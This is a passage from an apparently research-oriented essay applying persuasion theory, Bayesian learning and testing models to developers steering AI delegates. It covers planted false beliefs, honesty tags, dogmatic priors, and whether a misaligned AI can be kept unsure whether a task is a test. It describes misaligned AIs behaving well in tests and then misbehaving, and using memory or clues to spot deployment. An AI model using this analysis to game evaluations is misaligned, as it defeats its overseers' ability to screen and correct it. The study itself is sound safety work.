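Lie detection has no effect if the principal can be vague. Suppose the principal may also say "risky or safe", which is never false. It says this about all 30 risky tasks and 30 of the safe ones, and says "safe" about the other 40. When the delegate hears "risky or safe", it believes the task has a 0.5 probability of being risky, so it is cautious on those 60 tasks. Even a perfect detector never finds a lie, because every message is true. Min and Ederer also prove that with three or more possible states, detection has no effect on either side's payoff, even if the principal must name a single state.

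*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies a sender whose messages must include the truth but can also include other possibilities. A ban on lying can sometimes replace commitment. Min and Ederer cite a result by Titova that, with two actions and enough possible states, a sender restricted in this way can reach its full commitment payoff in equilibrium. Suppose the delegate faces one of 100 numbered tasks and doesn't know which. The principal says "it is one of these 60" and lists the 30 risky tasks and 30 safe ones. The principal doesn't need to promise not to say this when the task is one of the other 40, because the statement would then be false.

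When checking takes effort, vague claims may also escape scrutiny. In *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, Sadakane and Tam (2022) analyze a sender that makes no commitments and a receiver that must spend effort to inspect claims. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with the best news state it precisely and truthfully, and senders with the worst news make the same claims falsely, so the receiver inspects precise claims at random. Senders whose news is in between make a vague claim, which the receiver never inspects. So even if an AI delegate checks every factual statement in its briefing and finds them all true, the briefing may still influence its choices.

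### How many tests overturn a planted belief

A planted belief is false, so it has no such protection. Suppose developers train a delegate to believe, at odds of 99 to 1, that a software library corrupts data, although the library is sound. The delegate can run the library on test data. A sound library always gives a clean run, and a faulty one would give a clean run a third of the time, so each clean run triples the odds that the library is sound.

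By Bayes's rule, each clean run divides the odds by 3. After four runs they are 99/81, still slightly in favor of the falsehood, and after five they are 99/243, or about 0.4 to 1. If the delegate starts at 9,999 to 1, it needs nine runs. In general, the number of tests n that brings the belief below even odds must satisfy

n > log(starting odds) / log(strength of each test).

The number of tests the delegate needs grows with the logarithm of its initial odds on the falsehood, because each test multiplies the odds. If the principal makes the false belief a hundred times stronger, the delegate needs only about four more tests to overturn it, however strong the belief already was. The principal gains much more by choosing a falsehood that is hard to test. If each test favored the truth by only 1.1 to 1, the delegate would need 49 tests to overturn odds of 99 to 1.

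The delegate needs more tests if they can give wrong results. With a test that is right 75% of the time, each result shifts the odds by a factor of 3, toward the truth if the result is correct and away from it if wrong. The delegate then needs five more correct results than wrong ones, which takes ten tests on average. It may also require better than even odds before it acts. If wrongly trusting the library would be 99 times as bad as wrongly avoiding it, the delegate needs nine clean runs instead of five.

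Tests that share a flaw are much less useful. Suppose the delegate thinks there is a 2% chance that its test environment would report a clean run whatever the library did. If the library is faulty, the probability of n clean runs is then 0.02 + 0.98/3<sup>n</sup>, which never falls below 0.02. However many runs the delegate does, they can shift its odds toward the truth by a factor of at most 50. If it started with odds of 99 to 1 that the library was faulty, it would still think a fault more likely than not.

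| Chance that all the tests share the flaw | Clean runs needed to overturn odds of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 5 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 2% | Never |

The remedy is a different kind of test. If the delegate has two environments, each with an independent 2% chance of being flawed, five clean runs are again enough, with three in one and two in the other. An AI system that checks everything with tools its developer supplies may have good reason to worry about shared flaws, so access to one outside source could help it more than a thousand extra runs.

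The delegate also has to think the tests are worth running. At odds of 99 to 1, a single clean run can't change its decision, so one run is worth nothing. All five runs together raise its expected payoff by only about 0.006, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. If testing uses even a little time or other resources, the delegate might not start.

### Delegates that compare notes

A principal with several delegates can send each a private message. Suppose one delegate is cautious when it believes a task is at least 50% likely to be risky, and another only when it believes the risk is at least 75%. Of 100 tasks, 30 are risky, and the principal warns both delegates about all 30. It also warns the first about 30 safe tasks and the second about 10 of those safe tasks. The first is then cautious on 60% of tasks and the second on 40%.

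If the delegates share their messages, the first learns that the second got an all-clear on 20 of the tasks the first was warned about. The second always gets a warning when a task is risky, so those tasks must be safe. The first delegate's caution falls to 40%, and no set of shared messages would give the principal a higher average than that.

*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) shows how much worse this can get with an example in which a seller advertises privately to three buyers: one easy to persuade, one moderately cautious and one extremely skeptical. If the product is good, all three get a recommendation to buy. If it is bad, the skeptical buyer gets one only 0.1% of the time. If the skeptical buyer shows the others a message that advises against buying, they know the product is bad. Such sharing reduces the seller's expected payoff from a bad product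 (revenue minus production costs) from about 0.9 to 0.002.

The seller can protect itself by making negative messages less revealing. When the product is good, the seller flips a coin for each buyer to decide whether to recommend it, so a negative message no longer proves that the product is bad. The seller must also recommend bad products only a quarter as often as before. Its payoff from a bad product is then about 0.22, even if any one message leaks.

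Haghtalab and colleagues generalize this by showing that if each delegate sees at most k leaked messages, the principal can always secure at least 1/2<sup>k+2</sup> of what it would get with perfect privacy. This is 1/8 for one leak and 1/32 for three. The loss can grow this quickly when the principal needs the delegates to act together, so that losing one spoils what the others contribute. When each extra delegate adds less than the one before, the loss grows only in proportion to k.

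The guarantee is limited because, with n delegates, about log n leaks can leave the principal no better off than if it had sent every message publicly. For a thousand delegates, that is on the order of ten leaked messages each. The paper concludes that protecting against every possible leak is mostly impossible without a large loss.

Random leaks do less damage. If one of the three buyers, chosen at random, broadcasts their message, the seller can keep about two-thirds of its original payoff. It does this by always advising the skeptical buyer not to buy, whatever the product's quality, so that buyer's message reveals nothing if it leaks.

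These problems arise only when some delegates are easier to persuade than others. If the delegates are copies of one AI model with the same goals and prior, the principal can give them all the same report, and they learn nothing by comparing reports. Running a separate scan for each copy would be a mistake, because the copies could pool the results. With three independent scans, each with a false-alarm rate of 3/7, all three would give a false warning on only about 8% of safe tasks, and the copies would be cautious on about 36% of all tasks instead of 60%.

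### What one exposed falsehood costs

In Min and Ederer's model, the delegate learns nothing new about the principal from catching a lie, because it already knows how often the principal lies. A real delegate is usually unsure how honest its principal is, so catching one lie gives it reason to doubt the principal's other messages, including the true ones.

Suppose the delegate is 95% sure that its principal is honest. An honest principal warns about all risky tasks and mistakenly warns about 1% of safe ones. A manipulative principal warns about all risky tasks and 80% of safe ones. With the usual prior of 0.3, a warning raises the delegate's belief that a task is risky to 0.90. Then the delegate checks one warning and finds it was false. A manipulator is 80 times as likely to give a false warning about a safe task, so the delegate's confidence that the principal is honest falls to 19%. The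 next warning raises its belief that the task is risky only to 0.40, which is too low to make it cautious. After one mistake, an honest principal can no longer get the delegate to be careful, even on risky tasks.

An all-clear that the delegate confirms helps restore its trust in the principal, because manipulators seldom give one. A single confirmed all-clear on a safe task is enough to make the next warning effective again, with a belief of 0.53. More correct warnings don't restore trust, since both kinds of principal warn about risky tasks.

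Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, also start from a receiver that may refuse to be persuaded because it can't monitor the sender. They require that the sender, once it knows the truth, never has to send a message it likes less than silence. The original 60% scan meets this condition, because the delegate is bold after an all-clear and would be bold after silence too. But the principal is still tempted to turn all-clears into warnings.

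### Should developers deceive AI systems?

Developers already tell AI models many false things, mostly to test them. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden argues that this could become a problem if developers later want to bargain with a misaligned AI. They might offer it payment for revealing its goals or for not hiding its abilities in a test. The AI would have good reason to doubt the offer, because humans control much of what it sees and remembers and have often put it in made-up situations.

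Finnveden proposes three policies that developers could adopt separately or together. Developers would not deceive AIs about deals or stage fake ones. They would choose a string of text, an "honesty string", and never lie when it is present. And they would compensate an AI that harmed its own interests by helping them, especially if they had deceived it.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes what such a policy might look like at an AI company. Only designated staff could use the honesty tags, and software would filter the tags out of everyone else's messages. The company would log each use and publish a compliance report every quarter. It would also promise not to remove evidence of its own violations from the training data. These measures are meant to leave a public record that future models can read. A company could fake such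 a record, but the draft suggests that advanced models may be able to tell real discussions from synthetic ones.

The tags are useful only if they almost never appear on false statements. Suppose developers stage 99 fake offers for every real one. An AI that can't tell them apart should give any offer a 1% chance of being real. If every real offer has the tag and only one fake in a thousand does, a tagged offer is 91% likely to be real. If one fake in a hundred has the tag, that probability drops to about 50%.

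In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning to its AI model, Claude, and tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation. This is a weaker promise than one never to mislead Claude, because Anthropic decides what Claude needs to know. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting its explanations, which is sensible if Claude might one day doubt them.

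The case for limited deception is that some safety work depends on it. Developers stage opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, to see whether an AI takes them. They may also train a model on false information about weapons so it is less useful to criminals, or mislead it about security measures so it can't easily get around them. Finnveden defends all three. He thinks developers could get most of the benefit by telling the AI that some of what it has learned about these topics is false, without saying which parts.

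He finds behavioral experiments harder to reconcile with honesty. Researchers put a model in strange situations to learn how it generalizes. The more varied these situations are, the more reason the model has to doubt any unusual situation, including a genuine offer. Forethought notes that if a company always made its honesty policy clear to a model, researchers could not study how the model behaves when it doesn't know it is an AI. The draft therefore allows versions of the model that don't know the policy, but bans making them fake offers of cooperation, except in some adversarial testing.

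The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI can tell which rules apply to it at a given moment. Neither position requires a total ban on lying or a general license to lie. A lie told in a test does little damage to trust elsewhere if the AI can recognize the channel where the developer has promised to be honest, and a lot if it can't. Recognition is hard to guarantee, because an AI would probably need outside tools to verify a cryptographic proof of who is speaking, and the developer could tamper with those tools. This makes a strong case for the developer to start building a record of kept promises early, since it can't produce a long one on the day it needs it.

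Any such policy is hard to apply to planted beliefs, because a model can check a statement in a conversation for a tag but may not be able to reason the same way about a belief that came from training. Forethought tentatively proposes that developers train in only beliefs that it would be acceptable to tell a model that doesn't know the honesty policy. This rule would exclude a planted belief about a deal but could permit one about virology.

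Disclosing the practice would help preserve trust but weaken the planted belief. If developers tell a model that a tenth of what it learned about virology is false, and it can't tell which tenth, it should give each claim odds of about 9 to 1 of being true. The model would then need three tests of the kind described above to reject a falsehood, rather than the five it would need at 99 to 1.

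## When can a false belief survive experience?

An AI system sees how its jobs turn out, so it gets evidence without looking for it, but only about the actions it takes. Developers trained the delegate from the previous section to believe, falsely, that a software library corrupts data. It therefore avoids the library and uses a slower tool, which works as expected. Because it never sees how the library performs, its belief is unchanged after a thousand jobs.

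A self-confirming belief is a false belief that leads its holder to act in ways that never produce evidence against it. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes this in terms of passive and active learning. People learn passively from the consequences of what they do, but they have to experiment to learn about things they don't do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) built a theory of games on this idea. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. The players can repeat the game forever without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

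False pessimistic beliefs survive experience much better than false optimistic ones, because a delegate avoids an option it thinks is bad but will choose one it wrongly thinks is excellent and discover the mistake. A principal therefore has a better chance of using a falsehood to keep a delegate away from something than to draw it towards something. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, show that false beliefs about untried actions also underlie the Lucas critique, an objection to the way economists predict the effects of new policies.

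### When a single trial is worth the risk

A delegate might try the feared option just to learn about it. Suppose that in each period it chooses between a safe option that pays 0.5 and an untried option. The untried option pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, so the delegate can find out which from one trial. It believes with probability p that the untried option pays 1. It values a payoff one period away at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is its discount factor and is close to 1 for a patient delegate.

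If the option is bad, the delegate loses 0.5 once and goes back to the safe option. If it is good, the delegate gains 0.5 now and in every later period, which is worth 0.5/(1 − δ) in total. Trying it once is worthwhile when

p > 0.5(1 − δ) / (1 − 0.5δ).

A delegate that ignores the future needs p to be above 50%. This threshold falls to 9% at δ = 0.9 and to 1% at δ = 0.99.

A planted belief is therefore less likely to survive when the delegate is patient. If developers train a delegate to believe at odds of 99 to 1 that the option is bad, the delegate still assigns a probability p of 1% to the option being good. That is just above the exact threshold of 0.99% at δ = 0.99, so the delegate tries the option at the first opportunity.

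The principal could make the delegate fear something worse than a wasted period. If the delegate believes that a bad option would also cause a one-off loss of 100, the threshold at δ = 0.99 rises back to about 67%. But a more patient delegate would still take the risk when the option is much less likely to be good, because any fixed loss is small compared with a long enough stream of gains. Only a fear of permanent harm keeps the threshold from falling as the delegate becomes more patient. If the delegate believes that a bad option would leave it with nothing for ever, the threshold stays at 50%.

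| Discount factor δ | Bad case wastes one period | Bad case also costs 100 | Bad case ends all future pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 17% | 50% |

Making the safe option better also discourages trials, without deceiving the delegate. If the safe option's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold at δ = 0.99 rises from 1% to 8%, and with a reward of 0.99 the threshold is about 50%. The delegate then has little to gain from a trial, whatever it believes.

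In practice, one trial rarely shows whether an option is good, and a delegate can give up on a good option after bad luck. Suppose the untried option pays 1 in 70% of trials if it is good and in 30% if it is bad, and the delegate initially considers the two equally likely. At δ = 0.9, it does best to stop once failures outnumber successes by two. A good option has a (3/7)², or 18%, chance of ever falling that far behind. At δ = 0.99, the delegate does best to wait until failures lead by four, which happens to a good option 3% of the time. After stopping, it gets no more evidence, so it never discovers its mistake.

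Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, analyzed a shop that chooses among a few prices without knowing how customers will respond to each. Even if the shop follows the best possible plan for learning and earning, it may never find out which price is best.

Incomplete learning means a planted belief can last even if it isn't strong enough to prevent trials. Suppose the principal convinces the delegate that a good option is only 10% likely to be good. At δ = 0.99, the delegate tries the option but gives up once failures outnumber successes by two. The false belief survives this way 18% of the time, and in those cases the delegate has some evidence for it.

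### Beliefs about situations that seldom arise

Patient people should test their superstitions, yet some superstitions last for centuries. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, try to explain this with a law from the Code of Hammurabi. A person accused of a crime had to jump into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got the accused's house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law depended on people believing that the river was more likely to drown the guilty. The puzzle is why the authorities used accusers and a river when they could have taught everyone that lightning strikes criminals.

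*Superstition and Rational Learning* argues that a belief that lightning punishes criminals would not survive, because patient young people who grew up with it would commit a few crimes to see what happened, and would learn that lightning strikes the innocent just as often. Under the river trial, a young criminal really does face punishment, and learns that crime isn't worth it. The false belief is about what happens to someone who makes a false accusation. There are few crimes, so hardly anyone gets the chance to test that belief, and a witness who learned the truth might wait a lifetime for another chance to use it.

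The example in the table works the same way. At δ = 0.99, a delegate that can use the untried option in every period will try it if p is above 1%. If the chance comes up in only one period in a hundred, the threshold is 33%. A delegate can therefore correct a planted belief about an everyday tool through experience much more easily than one about what happens during a rare emergency.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that among very patient players who learn rationally, false beliefs can survive in the long run if they concern events at least two deviations away from normal play. The proof covers games in which each player moves at most once, no player is indifferent between two of its own moves, and only nature randomizes. Players can start with strong beliefs, as long as those beliefs do not rule anything out completely.

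The result is weaker if some crimes happen for reasons unrelated to learning, because witnesses then get more chances to act and more reason to experiment. For any given level of patience, the superstition survives if such crimes are rare enough, but the highest rate at which it survives falls to zero as patience increases.

### A prior that no experience can change

In the theory of universal agents, the belief that deviating might cause permanent harm can keep an agent on almost any course of action. The standard agent in this theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. It updates by Bayes's rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a model of an extremely capable learner.

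Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the wrong prior can make AIXI follow any policy a computer could carry out. A policy is a rule that says what to do after every possible history. Take any such policy, any universal prior, and any number ε greater than zero. There is then another universal prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, under which the policy's next action is the only optimal one as long as two conditions hold:

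- The agent has followed the policy up to now.
- Under the original prior, the agent's expected average reward from continuing to follow it is above ε.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that it discounts the future enough for its total reward to be finite.

The proof adds one environment to the original prior and gives it most of the weight. In this environment, everything happens as the original prior predicts until the agent departs from the policy. From then on, its reward is always zero. Leike and Hutter call this hell. The new prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and the original prior a weight of ε/2, so an agent that follows the policy always assigns hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε).

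With ε = 0.01, that is about 99%. Suppose the policy earns an average reward of 0.02 out of a possible 1. If the agent disobeys, it expects 0 in the 99% of cases where hell is real and at most 1 in the rest, an average of less than 0.01. It therefore obeys. Its belief never changes, because hell and the original prior give the same probability to everything it sees while it obeys. In the previous section, by contrast, each clean run of the library divided the odds on the falsehood by 3.

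Greater intelligence doesn't help an agent escape a false belief. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

The theorem has several limits. An agent that expects almost no reward from obeying will depart from the policy, because it has little to lose. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts bits well, because it isn't afraid of what happens later. The result also fails if the agent looks further ahead as time goes on and considers only environments in which it can always recover from its mistakes, since hell isn't one of them. A single accidental departure from the policy could also end the agent's fear, because if it then received any reward, it would know that it wasn't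 in hell.

Later work has not removed the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to more kinds of prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable reason AIXI can fail to learn to act well. For a principal, though, the theorem mainly proves that such a prior exists, and developers can't set a language model's prior this precisely. A belief they plant in training is about something in the world, and it usually has consequences the model can check without disobeying.

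### Delegates that explore anyway

AIXI remains trapped because it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues study an agent that explores more. It draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again.

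They prove that this agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible, whatever bias its prior has, provided the prior gives the true environment some weight and the set of environments is countable. A delegate that gives the untried option a 1% chance of being good would try it in about one draw in a hundred, so after 500 draws there is a 99% chance that it has done so. The feared loss of 100 makes no difference, because when the delegate draws a world in which the option is good, it acts as if there were no danger.

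This kind of exploration can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first always pays slightly less than 1, exactly one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With a hundred other machines and a hundred rounds, an agent that maximizes expected reward stays with the first machine and loses almost nothing. An agent that explores by sampling tries about fifty machines before it finds the best one, and earns about half as much.

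It is also dangerous. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent with this guarantee has to explore every trap, since any of them might contain treasure. Once it is caught in a trap it can't escape, all its actions are equally bad, so it technically counts as acting optimally. Their proof that its losses become small relative to the time it has spent assumes that it can recover from mistakes. Leike and Hutter raise the same objection to BayesExp, an agent that explores to gain as much information as possible. It has to take actions that it knows are very likely to have extremely bad results.

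A developer who relies on planted beliefs would therefore want a delegate that doesn't explore in this way. So would a developer who has told the delegate the truth about a real danger, because a delegate that tests every warning for itself is hard to protect as well as hard to deceive.

### Finding out without a trial

A delegate can often learn about a dangerous action without taking it, by reading records of what happened to others, running a simulation, or watching another system try. These methods avoid the feared loss, so making the delegate more afraid of the action doesn't deter it from using them.

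The delegate from the earlier example gives the untried option a 1% chance of being good and fears a loss of 100. At δ = 0.99, it won't try the option until it is 67% sure the option is good. Five independent records of past use, each favoring the good case by 3 to 1, would raise its belief from 1% to 71%, and it would then try the option. Without the fear of loss, it would have tried the option with no records at all.

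The dogmatic prior avoids this problem because the punishment it predicts is for the agent's own disobedience and has no other observable consequences. A planted belief would need the same feature to be equally secure. For example, "This library corrupts data" implies that other users' data is corrupted too, which is much more than "You will be shut down if you use this library" implies, though the second belief still suggests that a record of earlier shutdowns should exist.

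Watching others helps only if some of them try the feared option. Copies of one model share its planted beliefs, so they may all avoid the same thing, and a log of their experiences would contain nothing about it. *Bandit Social Learning With Exploration Episodes* finds a related problem even among agents that have a reason to explore. Each agent makes a short run of decisions, as a user might when working with an AI. The agents explore within their own runs, but together they explore too little, and their total losses grow in proportion to time, in typical cases as well as the worst ones.

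In the example, if a copy makes 20 decisions and cares only about those, trying the option is worthwhile when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the planted p is 1%, no copy ever tries it, even if there are a million copies. If a thousand copies share their records and each cares about the results of all of them, the threshold drops to about 1 in 20,000, and one copy would try the option for the benefit of the rest. How long a planted belief lasts may therefore depend on both how much each copy can remember and whether the copies have a common goal.

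### When the truth is not among the possibilities

In all these examples, the delegate gives the truth some probability. A delegate can also hold a false belief because it never considers the truth, and then even a lot of relevant evidence may not correct it.

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) analyze an agent that considers only certain descriptions of the world, all of which may be wrong. The agent ends up believing the description that best fits the data it sees, and takes the best action given that belief. Since its actions affect which data it sees, they also affect which description fits best. Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the descriptions include the true one.

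Suppose a delegate thinks that a library fails on either 10% or 40% of jobs, and never considers that the rate may depend on the job. In fact, the library fails on 20% of jobs overall and on 30% of the hardest ones. If the delegate believes the 10% figure, it uses the library for everything and sees failures on 20% of jobs. Both figures are wrong, but after a hundred typical jobs the evidence favors 10% over 40% by about 111 to 1.

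A delegate that starts out believing in the 40% rate uses the library only as a last resort, on the hardest jobs. It sees failures on 30% of them, which fits 40% much better than 10%. So each belief leads to behavior that produces evidence for it, and more experience makes the delegate more confident of something false. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) studies which beliefs of this kind can last in the long run and finds that the answer depends on the agent's initial belief. In this example, a principal that could choose the delegate's starting belief could choose which belief it ends up with.

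Such errors may survive competition between delegates, even though developers replace models that perform badly. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) uses an evolutionary model in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and views of the world that lead to better actions become more common. An error can survive in this model because a more accurate view would lead to a worse action.

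Suppose that on ordinary jobs the library fails less than 20% of the time and the alternative fails 22% of the time. The delegate that believes the library's failure rate is 10% uses the library, which is the right choice. A new model that also considers a rate of 25% would find that 25% fits the data better, switch to the alternative, and fail more often. If developers select for results, they would keep the older model, even though its belief is less accurate.

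### Persuading a delegate that learns

A principal that steers a delegate with designed signals, rather than a planted belief, doesn't give it a false belief that experience could correct. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a principal that sends signals to a learning delegate over many rounds without making any commitment. The delegate doesn't know how the principal's signal works and doesn't need to know the prior. It learns from past payoffs how to respond to each message. Lin and Chen assume that it learns well enough to have no regret, which means that in the long run no fixed rule for responding to messages would have given it a noticeably better average payoff. Many common learning algorithms meet this standard.

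If the principal uses the same signal in every round, its average payoff approaches what it could get by committing to a signal for a fully rational delegate. In the running example, that is caution on 60% of tasks. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a delegate that responds almost optimally to what it has seen so far. A long record of consistent behavior can therefore substitute for a commitment, as long as the delegate later learns how its choices turned out.

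While the delegate is still learning, its mistakes can hurt the principal considerably. One of Lin and Chen's examples has the same payoff differences as the running example, so their formula applies here. Suppose the delegate's mistakes reduce its own payoff by an average of only 0.01 per task. In the worst case for the principal, every mistake is an ignored warning. The principal then does best to make its warnings more convincing, so that they raise the delegate's belief to 0.57 instead of 0.5. With those warnings, it can guarantee caution on only 46% of tasks. If the average loss falls to 0.0001, the guarantee rises to 58%.

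Lin and Chen show that the principal can't get more than slightly above 60% caution by changing its signal as the delegate learns, provided the delegate meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. Under this standard, for each message and each action, the delegate could not have done noticeably better by switching to some other action every time it took that action in response to that message. If the delegate's mistakes average 0.01, the most caution the principal could get in the running example is about 61%. This limit holds even if the principal knows exactly how the delegate learns.

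Some common algorithms meet only the weaker standard, and a principal can exploit them. Lin and Chen give an example with two states and three actions, in which a principal facing a rational delegate can get a payoff of at most 0. The delegate in the example favors whichever action would have earned the most in the past after the same message. For the first half of the rounds, the principal uses one message for each state. Then it swaps them. After one of the messages, the delegate soon drops its old action, but its past experience also counts against the obvious replacement, so it chooses the third action. This happens in the state where the principal benefits from that action. The principal averages about 0.5 per round.

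This trick wouldn't work in the running example, which has only two actions. A delegate of this kind follows a warning only while at least half of the past warnings have been genuine, so the principal still needs a genuine warning for every false one. With more actions, a delegate that learns from its whole history may be easier to manipulate than one that never learns.

Lin and Chen's limit on the principal also depends on the delegate having no private information. They cite earlier work on related games in which a principal sometimes does much better against a learner that has some. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the delegate has its own source of evidence, and the principal doesn't know how accurate that source is. The principal announces a signal in each round and tries to improve it over time, while the delegate takes the best action for that round. A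 delegate that considered later rounds could do better by acting more skeptical than it was, because the principal would then have to give it more informative signals.

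## Can a delegate be kept unsure whether a task is a test?

A principal can test a delegate before giving it real work, but a misaligned AI that recognizes the test will behave well until it has passed, so the principal learns nothing. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask what tests can achieve if the AI can't tell them from the real task. The principal shapes what the AI believes about its situation, but doesn't have to make it believe anything false. The AI can know how many tests there are and what it takes to pass, as long as it doesn't know which round it is in.

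### Tests without memory

In their model, the AI is either aligned or misaligned, and the principal doesn't know which. The principal runs N tests that look exactly like the real task. The AI remembers nothing from earlier rounds, which a developer could arrange by starting a fresh copy each time. The principal deploys the AI (gives it the real task) only if it behaved well in every test.

If the principal doesn't deploy the AI, everyone gets 0. If it does, the payoffs are:

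| What the AI does on the real task | Principal | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well | G | −1 |
| Misbehaves | −1 | R |

G is the principal's gain from a job done well, relative to the harm from a job done badly. R is the misaligned AI's gain from misbehaving, relative to what it loses by doing the job as the principal wants. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the principal, so it always behaves well.

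Suppose R = 1 and G = 0.5. A misaligned AI that always behaves well gets deployed and ends up with −1. If it always misbehaves, the principal never deploys it and it gets 0. It can do better by mixing the two. Every round looks the same to it, so it has to behave well with the same probability p in each, and it can't plan to be good in the tests and bad afterwards. Its expected payoff is

p<sup>N</sup> × (R − (R + 1)p).

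The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is what the AI expects to get once deployed. The best choice of p is

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1),

and with R = 1 the second fraction is 1/2.

| Number of tests | Misaligned AI behaves well in each round | It passes every test | Principal deploys after a pass if its prior for misalignment is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 33% |
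| 1 | 25% | 25% | 76% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.6% | 98% |
| 9 | 45% | 0.08% | 99.9% |

The first benefit, which Chen and colleagues call the screening effect, is that a misaligned AI usually misbehaves in at least one test and so reveals that it is misaligned. The second, the disciplining effect, is that a misaligned AI that passes every test may still behave well on the real task because it can't tell that the task is real. With four tests, such an AI behaves well on the real task 40% of the time.

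Adding tests makes any given round more likely to be a test, so the AI behaves well more often. But the AI also has to pass more tests, and the paper proves that this second effect always outweighs the first.

With four tests, the AI misbehaves 60% of the time even though it should be more than 99% sure in every round that it is being tested, so it isn't misbehaving because it mistakes a test for the real task. Behaving well in one test benefits the AI only if it also passes the other three, which has a probability of 0.064, and deployment is then worth only 0.2 to it. Over four tests, the expected gain from behaving well is 0.0512. Misbehaving on the real task is worth 2 more than behaving well, but the AI reaches that task only 2.56% of the time, so the expected gain from misbehaving is also 0.0512. Because the two gains are equal, the AI is willing to choose randomly between behaving well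 and misbehaving.

### When a misaligned AI is worth deploying

The principal gains from deploying an AI it knows to be misaligned only if the AI behaves well with probability above 1/(G + 1). The AI gains from deployment only if it behaves well with probability below R/(R + 1). In the example, the principal would need more than 2/3 and the AI would accept at most 1/2, so the principal can do no better than screen out misaligned AIs.

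With R = 4 and G = 1, the principal needs the AI to behave well only 50% of the time, and the AI would accept doing so up to 80% of the time. The principal can then run many tests and commit to deploying any AI that behaves well in at least a set share of them, just under 80%. A misaligned AI will behave well just often enough to qualify, and deploying it gives the principal about 0.6, compared with 0 for screening it out.

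This arrangement depends on the promise. Without it, a principal that expects to profit from a misaligned AI would deploy it whatever the tests show, and an AI that foresees this has no reason to behave well. In equilibrium without commitment, the AI behaves well only 50% of the time and the principal gets nothing from deploying it. Screening needs no such promise, because the principal already wants to deploy the AI after enough passes and doesn't want to after a failed test.

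The assumption that a misaligned AI would rather sit idle than do the job properly is deliberately pessimistic. If it prefers doing the job properly to never being deployed, the principal can get it to always behave well by running enough tests. But Chen and colleagues note that an AI might behave worse if it expected the principal to replace it with another AI that has similar goals, a possibility the model leaves out.

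### If the AI remembers

An AI that remembers earlier rounds can count them. If it knows there are four tests, it behaves well four times and misbehaves on the fifth task.

The principal could make the number of tests random instead. Suppose it commits to running between zero and nine tests, with each number equally likely. A misaligned AI with R = 1 does best to misbehave in the first round, because if it waits and that round is real, it will have done the principal's work. The principal therefore catches it nine times in ten.

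When the draw is zero, the principal has promised to deploy an AI it hasn't tested. If the AI is as likely to be misaligned as not, the principal expects to lose 0.25 by keeping it, so it would rather break the promise. Chen and colleagues prove that every useful scheme of this kind has the same problem. It requires the principal to deploy at some round where a misaligned AI would certainly misbehave, and a worried principal won't do so when that round arrives. Without commitment, the principal can therefore do no better by testing an AI with memory than by deciding on its prior alone. In the example, that means deploying only if misalignment is less than 33% likely.

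Keeping an AI unsure whether a task is a test is a practical problem when the product saves notes between jobs. The principal would have to erase the notes or give the AI equally convincing ones in its tests.

### Clues that also turn up in tests

An AI could also infer from its surroundings whether it is being tested. Chen and colleagues allow for this by giving the AI a clue in each round, which may depend on whether the task is real and on everything that has happened so far. They prove that a principal that commits to deploying only after a perfect record can still screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly, given enough tests, as long as each possible clue has at least some fixed minimum probability of appearing in any test. Clues may be strong evidence of deployment, but the proof does not cover clues that never appear in tests or that become ever rarer in them as the number of tests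 grows.

In the proof, the AI now chooses how often to behave well after each clue. If it behaved well more than R/(R + 1) of the time after every clue, it would expect to lose from being deployed. So after at least one clue, it behaves well at most R/(R + 1) of the time, or half the time when R = 1. That clue keeps coming up in tests, so the AI eventually misbehaves in one of them.

The argument also gives a limit on how many tests the principal needs. If every clue has at least a probability ε of appearing in each test, and R = 1, a misaligned AI passes N tests with probability at most

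(1 − ε/2)<sup>N</sup>.

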